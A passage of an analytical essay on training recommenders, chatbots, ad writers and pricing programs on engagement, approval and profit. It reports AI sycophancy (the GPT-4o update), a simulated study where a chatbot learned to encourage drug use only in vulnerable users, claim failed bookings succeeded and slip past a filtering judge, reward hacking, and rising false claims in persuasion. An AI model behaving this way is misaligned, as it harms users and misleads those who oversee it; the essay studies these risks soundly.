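Companies therefore use surrogates, early measures that predict the later outcome. Medical trials do the same when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform that rewards its recommendation system according to a weighted sum of viewing time, completed videos, likes, shares and comments. The platform's engineers set the weights by studying how each behaviour relates to the time people later spend in the app.

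A relationship of this kind can stop holding once a system optimises for it. People who share many videos may return often because they are sociable, in which case persuading others to share would not bring them back. To reduce this risk, *Save, Revisit, Retain* looks for a causal link between saving an item and returning to it, and reports higher retention in a live experiment with 24 million users.

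Spotify optimised podcast recommendations for listening over months. Maystre and colleagues assumed that a recommendation helps mainly by starting a habit with one show. An existing model predicted whether a person would try the show, and a new one, fitted to past records, predicted how much they would keep listening to it. People often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try. In one 60-day live test, listening time attributable to recommendations, as opposed to total listening time, rose by 81% among affected users. A larger test also found gains across the app.

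Sixty days is longer than the one-month limit Rohin Shah gave for RL episodes, but Spotify did not have to run 60-day episodes because it already had records of what millions of listeners had done. It also had to make strong assumptions about how recommendations work. In its offline experiments, those assumptions cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. A developer of general agents has no comparable records of agents running businesses, and no equally simple theory of what makes a business succeed.

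### Whether recommenders change people

A system rewarded according to a person's later behaviour can increase its reward by learning what the person likes or by making the person easier to please. Simulations strongly support the second possibility, but the evidence from real platforms is much weaker.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system trained only on immediate results could still learn to change its users. They began with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. Agents given standard training on the current round alone defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the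 best fifth. Agents that cooperated scored higher in later rounds, so the selection step often spread them, even though each agent was still trained only on the current round.

The researchers then built a toy news service. In this simulation, showing users an article always increases their interest in its topic, and they use the service more or less depending on whether the top article interests them. Population-based training made the recommenders better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers had designed the simulation so that users would change in any case. A remedy that moved learners between separate copies of the environment worked in the simple games but not in the news service.

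Something similar could happen when a company trains several short-sighted ranking models and keeps the one that brings the most people back. The selection would be far weaker than in the simulation, because a company compares a few versions instead of breeding from a population every few steps.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied RL recommenders using simulated users whose preferences drift with what they see. Some preferences make a user more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with an RL recommender that looked ahead. They also trained an RL recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their starting preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

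| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards one region, where they chose items they would not have valued earlier. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences this way, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but in the table it is about 30%, which few companies would give up voluntarily. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say that nobody has yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

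Field evidence shows that recommenders affect what people see and do, but not that recommenders have learned to reshape preferences. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* cites a study of a music-streaming site where the recommender reduced the variety of what people played. In *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022), two measures kept rising during a live test of a REINFORCE recommender. The researchers took this as a sign that users were changing in response to the recommender, but the model may also have been improving as it received new data.

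Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

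The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), and the political ones showed more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents afterwards. They valued the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued the political ones less, by 0.18. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though, by this measure, it gave them political tweets they said they wanted less.

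Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted would have reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. But partisanship would have fallen mostly because people would have seen fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility mostly because they would have seen fewer attacks on their own side. The pool held only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with a much larger pool might avoid favouring the reader's side.

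The audit captured a single moment and tested a ranking based on predicted engagement, not one trained by RL over long periods. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the feed algorithm on political hostility after up to three months. That experiment could not show whether people gradually learn to write angrier posts because the ranking spreads them.

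### Practice and litigation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently continued to lengthen the horizon while relying on old logs. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's method from single recommendations to sequences of them. The extended method multiplies the weights of successive actions, which increases the risk of noise. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the combined weight is 1,024.

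Satisfaction remains hard to train on directly. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), questionnaire answers are extremely sparse and most methods still use behaviour as a proxy. Generative recommenders, a newer design, replace some or all of the separate stages with one model that generates the identifiers of the items to show, much as a language model generates words. Developers can still train these models on clicks, viewing time or return visits.

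Courts have begun to award damages for designs that hold people's attention. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as holding the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $6 million and that both companies are appealing.

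The verdict concerns the design of whole services, so it does not establish that training a ranking model on engagement caused the harm. It is still relevant to Barak and Edelman's reply that firms will fix whatever hurts their profits, because heavy use raises revenue and the harm falls mainly on the user until a court makes the company pay. Engineers may even record heavy use as a success. *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, for example, reports that the number of daily users with more than two hours of activity rose 2.95% in live tests on a short-form service. A $6 million award is tiny for companies of this size, but it could matter a great deal if other juries make similar awards.

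### What a recommender can do

Recommendation systems act only by choosing which items to show and in what order. YouTube's ranking network has roughly 10,000 parameters, far fewer than a large language model. It cannot make a video, write to a viewer, spend money or edit the logs used to calculate its reward. If it learns to exploit its reward measure, it can do so only by promoting existing videos, such as ones with misleading thumbnails. Engineers can look at those videos and change the reward formula.

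Video creators respond to what the system rewards, which extends its influence. After YouTube switched to viewing time, it heard from some creators who were making their videos shorter and others who were making them longer, all hoping to satisfy the new measure. But the recommender can only show what people have already made, whereas a chatbot trained on engagement can write a new reply for each user.

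## Chatbots trained on user approval and engagement

A chatbot's developer can learn from its users' approval and engagement. Users express approval by, for example, pressing a thumbs-up button or picking the better of two replies. Engagement is how much they use the chatbot, such as whether they send another message or come back the next day. Collecting either kind of data costs the developer almost nothing.

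### Chai's reward for keeping a conversation going

Chai Research runs an app on which millions of people a day talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose what the chatbots said. The researchers reasoned that such a chatbot exists to entertain, that people who enjoy a conversation continue it, and that paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive.

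The researchers started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then labelled 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot reply. In one set of labels, a reply was good if the user sent at least one more message (later two). In another, it was good if the user did not press the button for a different reply. They also tried star ratings, but users gave the top rating 84% of the time, and these labels worked less well.

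A smaller language model, the reward model, learned from the labels to estimate how likely a user was to respond well to a reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest estimate.

Users' behaviour therefore changed the reward model's weights but not the chatbot's, which limits how much this method can change the replies users see. If the chatbot writes a declaration of love 1% of the time, a set of four drafts contains one about 4% of the time. Even a reward model that always scored such declarations highest could make them only about four times as common. RL has no such limit, because each update makes highly scored replies more likely in the next round. Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards RL and planned to train the chatbot itself on new conversations later.

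In live tests, adding a reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies made the chatbot's conversations about 50% longer. The team then tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. The figures are changes relative to the chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
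| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 points either way. The label that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so a company that cared about retention but trained on conversation length alone would have chosen the wrong label. Users who ask for another reply are dissatisfied with the one on the screen, so the result suggests that people return more because they like the replies than because the replies keep them talking, although it rests on only three versions. None of these measures shows whether the users were better off.

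The labels depended only on the next one or two messages. The team did not use the 30-day figure in training, but used it to compare finished reward models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's written instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

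OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good answers. It then uses RL with a reward that combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

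A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply about the café scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 30% of the weight on thumbs-ups, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. With 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favor flattery. Two changes that each add a few percentage points of weight could look harmless separately but together be enough to put the flattering reply ahead.

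OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live test seemed to like it. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

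*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a fuller account of that choice. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the live test. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

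Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release even when live tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is close to Christiano's prediction that horizons would lengthen, but how much they lengthen depends on how satisfaction is measured. An expert can judge a conversation immediately, whereas rewarding a model for users who still subscribe six months later would extend the horizon to six months.

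The episode gives some support to Barak and Edelman, who expect firms to fix problems that hurt the firms themselves. OpenAI reversed the update within days, after its most vocal users complained. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version it restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would lose the late-March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

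The same newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This does not establish that training on thumbs-ups caused the crises, and OpenAI says how much of a causal role AI played is still unsettled.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable, and psychiatrists who tested it found it better at recognising mental health problems. But so many users complained about its coldness that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

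### Choosing versions by return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) denies that the company is trying to hold people's attention. It says OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful.

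This is consistent with the reporting, since a company can want people to return without caring how long they stay. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the rate of daily and weekly returns had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Someone who asks one useful question every morning adds as much to the daily figure as someone who talks to the chatbot for six hours. But the figure also doesn't show whether people come back for help or for praise.

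OpenAI has a financial interest in its user numbers. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company reports record daily and weekly users, links that growth to its products and revenue, and treats advertising as one way to earn money from it.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up data and that it looks at usage patterns when it tests new versions. The link between HH's release and users' daily returns rests on accounts from OpenAI employees. Neither OpenAI nor those employees described return visits as a reward in training, so the claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to bring people back is an inference. The claim that GPT-4o itself had a goal of keeping people engaged requires a further inference, because a model rewarded for a single well-liked reply can learn to flatter users without having any goal about whether they return.

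| Measure | What the company used it for | Delay after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chai: the user continues, or doesn't ask for another reply | Training the reward model that picks replies | One or two messages |
| Chai: the user is active on day 30 | Comparing finished reward models | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Training GPT-4o | None to speak of |
| OpenAI: the user returns daily | Comparing finished versions of GPT-4o | A day or more |

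Choosing which finished version to release changes a model less than training does, because the company can only choose among habits the candidates already have, but the effect accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose a company tests five versions that differ at random and releases the one with the best return rate. On average, the winner's return rate will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five. If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with the return rate, the winner will also be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than average. If the company runs five such rounds, each time building five new versions around the last winner, flattery will rise by about 2.9 standard deviations in total, even though the company never used return visits as a reward. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its May 2025 account. The real shift would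 be smaller, since the company also selects for intelligence and safety and its testers can object.

The two forces also worked together. Training on thumbs-ups produced flattering candidates, and one of them did better in the live test. A company that sees good test results may then use more of the same training data. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that a shift to user feedback had significantly raised the number of daily ChatGPT users. A person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump".

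*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces more of the article. OpenAI showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred, which staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. People who worked on the model said this success led engineers to keep relying on user signals, despite warnings from some colleagues that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

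In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing, and that it had adjusted its training to avoid giving that feedback too much weight.

### Learning which users to manipulate

After the April update, the chatbot flattered so many people that they noticed almost at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulation how training on approval can produce a chatbot that misbehaves only with a few users, which is harder to spot.

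They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to be safe. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, and the researchers turned the users' reactions into thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. They trained the model on the best and worst conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. There were four settings:

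- In a therapy-style chat, users want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and reward the chatbot for encouraging them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool fails, and users can't see that it has failed.
- In an advice service, users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they do try it, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political conversations, users reveal their opinions and like to hear agreement.

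Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns, so the models learned these behaviours without a long horizon. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

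The researchers chose what their simulated users would reward, and they call the advice setting unrealistic, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward such behaviour. It does show that the model's earlier safety training did little to prevent the behaviour when simulated users rewarded it.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did, and gave the model some background on each person. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background did not describe the 2% as gullible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening when the percentage was smaller.

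Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an encouraging reply raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Giving that reply to everyone lowers the average rating by 0.48 (0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48). Giving it only to vulnerable users raises the average by 0.01, so a reward based on ratings favours a model that can tell the two groups apart. A company that looked at average ratings in a live test would see a tiny improvement at most. The real groups at risk may be smaller than 2%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

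Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the model's harmful behaviour only slightly but improved its scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour in any case. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

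In the second remedy, another language model judged each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline cases that got through. The kind of substitution Christiano worried about occurred in the booking service, where the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

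The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it almost never led to a better answer.

### Companion apps in 2026

Developers of companion apps have the most direct reason to train on engagement, because they sell conversation. Recent studies show why engagement would be a poor reward for these apps' models, but none documents how the developers train them.

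*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looked at which messages were followed by longer conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both prompt such messages and write more. A reward model like Chai's could still learn to score these messages highly, because it is trained to predict whether a user will continue, whatever the reason.

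People who keep using a chatbot, and so count as successes in a retention figure, may also be doing worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, and 439 completed the second round. Those who used chatbots more intensively at first tended later to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. Unhappy people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so the direction of cause is uncertain.

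*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to real conversations with companion chatbots. This method infers from behaviour the reward function that would best explain it. One tentative finding is that Replika, a companion app, gives more advice to users who are strongly attached to it. The method summarises a chatbot's tendencies but can't identify the reward its developer used, because the chatbot could get the same tendencies from imitation or written instructions.

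### Slow influence and open persuasion

A chatbot that talks to someone every day might also gradually change that person's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people on a chatbot service they built. Participants first used the service for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue subtly against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

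Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The main obstacle was that the service had few opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, the share reached only 60%. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to present it favourably. The effect was about five times as large as the covert one, and some of it remained three weeks later.

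These chatbots followed a prompt and were not trained on whether they changed anyone's mind. The results still suggest that a developer who rewarded changes of opinion would reinforce open argument long before slow, covert influence. Under the sample-size rule used earlier for the shop, with support starting at 50%, detecting a 21-point effect takes about 90 people per group, while detecting a 1-point effect takes 40,000. Rewards for slow influence would also arrive weeks later.

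Flattery does not face the same obstacle. A chatbot can bring up basic income only after someone mentions the economy, but it can praise the user in any conversation and get a thumbs-up immediately.

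## Advertisements and prices trained on clicks, sales and profit

Companies use RL to train software that writes to customers or sets prices, with advertisement clicks, completed sales or a day's profit as the reward. These outcomes are much closer to money than a thumbs-up, which earns a chatbot's developer nothing directly. The 2023 survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* already described this approach as a widely used way to improve measures such as the click-through rate, the share of an advertisement's views that lead to a click.

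### Meta's advertisement writer

Facebook advertisers who use Meta's Text Generation tool type in an advertisement and get back several rewritten versions. They can ignore these, edit them, or run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that do best. The first model behind the tool learned by imitating rewrites from a larger language model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a successor trained on clicks.

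They first had to separate the effect of the wording from everything else that attracts clicks. Many advertisers had already run several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. From these records the researchers built about 7 million pairs, each with a text that had done better and one that had done worse. A reward model then learned to give each text a score, r, so that

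P(A gets the higher click rate) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of doing better, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%.

On pairs left out of its training data, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors probably come from noise in the records. A text needed only 2,000 views to be included, and at that number of views a click rate of 3.1% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so some of the texts recorded as better had higher click rates only by chance.

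The researchers then used RL to train a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to write advertisements. The full reward was

reward = r − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the imitation model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Even so, after enough training the texts became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising, which is reward hacking. They therefore used a version from before the decline, which they chose with the help of a second reward model and a small comparison by human readers.

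For ten weeks from 16 February 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen US advertisers and an improved imitation model to another 17,632. The AdLlama group's click-through rate was 6.7% higher, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the gain was probably real, but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their advertisements, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8. The delivery system shows the best-performing version more often, so the extra versions may explain part of the gain.

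The test did not measure purchases, refunds or whether the texts were true. Jiang and colleagues call the click-through rate a proxy for purchases, and say they used it because purchases are rare and therefore noisier. Under the sample-size rule from the shop example, detecting a 6.7% improvement on a click rate of 3.1% takes about 111,000 views of each version. If one view in 1,000 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in purchases would take about 3.6 million views of each version.

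AdLlama was trained in a single round on old records and did not learn from the clicks its own texts received. Its horizon was one click. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, and they may catch false claims about their own products, but they also profit when false claims increase sales.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who commented on both and chose one.

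El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning it had written before that message. This works like a simple form of RL that reinforces winning messages but doesn't penalise losing ones. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

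They then tested the models on 1,024 new items of each kind. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Extra wins" are the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the same model before training exceeded 50%. "False content" means misrepresentation in the sales pitches and, in the speeches and posts, figures that were not in the source.

| Task and model | Extra wins | False content before | False content after |
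|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. Populist language in the speeches rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. One post about a bombing changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

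The paper's most quoted figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the abstract but come from Llama models trained in different ways. The sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, after which deception rose 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from text feedback. The 6.3% also measures share of sales rather than total sales. Each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, and the trained model won 56.3% of the contests, 6.3 percentage points above an even split.

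Many of the large relative increases also start from very low rates. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and its counts for the untrained Llama ranged from 18 to 26, so an increase of four is within the judge's own variation. The increase in invented figures in Qwen's social-media posts is much more convincing. The number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, and the three counts after training were almost identical.

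The judge's questions were crude as well. For disinformation, it checked only whether a text contained numbers that were missing from the source, so a false statement without a number did not count. For misrepresentation, it looked for text that recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive trade practices, which is an indirect way to find false product descriptions. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 16 to 18 of 20 examples for each question.

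Even the increase in Qwen's posts may not come entirely from the audience's preferences. If 1.7% of a model's drafts contain an invented figure, about 3.3% of pairs include at least one. Imitating the winners could therefore raise the share to at most about 3.3%, even if the audience always preferred the invention. The share after training was 4.8%, so something else probably contributed. Fine-tuning may have made the model generally less careful. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from rewarding popularity, but El and Zou did not do this.

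### Simulated customers and real ones

The simulated audience is another weak point. Some of its members had biographies of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19%. Invented figures in election speeches showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. But the trained models mostly won by larger margins with this audience, so a model can become more popular without every harm getting worse.

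El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's pitches from before and after text feedback. Across 925 choices, the 38 participants preferred the newer pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% found in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers had realistic tastes in sales pitches. But the participants didn't spend any money, and they couldn't check the pitches against the products.

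Simulated customers can resist a sale less than real ones do. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, Chen had a language model write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one. The model closely matched the customers who eventually paid. But among those who did not, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers kept asking about the price when the real ones had lost interest. A sales agent trained on such simulated customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works.

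El and Zou reply that people may send AI agents to do their shopping. A seller's model would then be writing for other models, so training it on simulated buyers would match its actual job. They also found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data but accepted their sales and social-media data, so a company could train a persuasive sales model there with few obstacles.

A developer can reduce false claims by training against them. Javo, a commercial sales agent, first learned to imitate sellers in real conversations. It then learned from 190,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught it not to invent discounts or make claims that were not in the catalogue. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports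 a live test on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), and return rates did not rise. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies, against 0.56% for a GPT-5.2 agent with the same tools.

A version of Javo trained without the 34,000 examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark than the full version, 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01. But on a test of following a shop's policies, it scored 58%, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training. On these figures, training for sales alone made the agent less reliable, and including the examples corrected this while lowering the sales score only slightly. A company in close competition could still be tempted to leave them out, especially if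 it measures only revenue.

Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% over no agent and by 16.9% over the GPT-5.2 agent, which surprisingly implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no agent. A poor sales agent might drive customers away, but the result needs confirmation from someone with no stake in the product.

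### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and by 2015 more than a third of the sellers in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices. Older programs follow rules that people write, while newer ones can experiment with prices and learn from the resulting profits.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied what happens when competing firms all use programs that learn. They simulated a market in which two firms set prices at the same time, round after round. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of RL, with the following set-up:

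- The state, which is everything the program can see, is a short record of both firms' recent prices.
- The action is one price from a fixed list.
- The reward is the firm's own profit in that round.

The program keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of state and price. Q estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that state, with later profits discounted. After each round the program updates one entry:

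new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. Suppose an entry is 1,000, the round's profit is 150, and the highest entry in the next state is 1,100. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new value is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (150 + 0.95 × 1,100), or 1,019.5. The program usually charges the price with the highest Q, but sometimes tries one at random.

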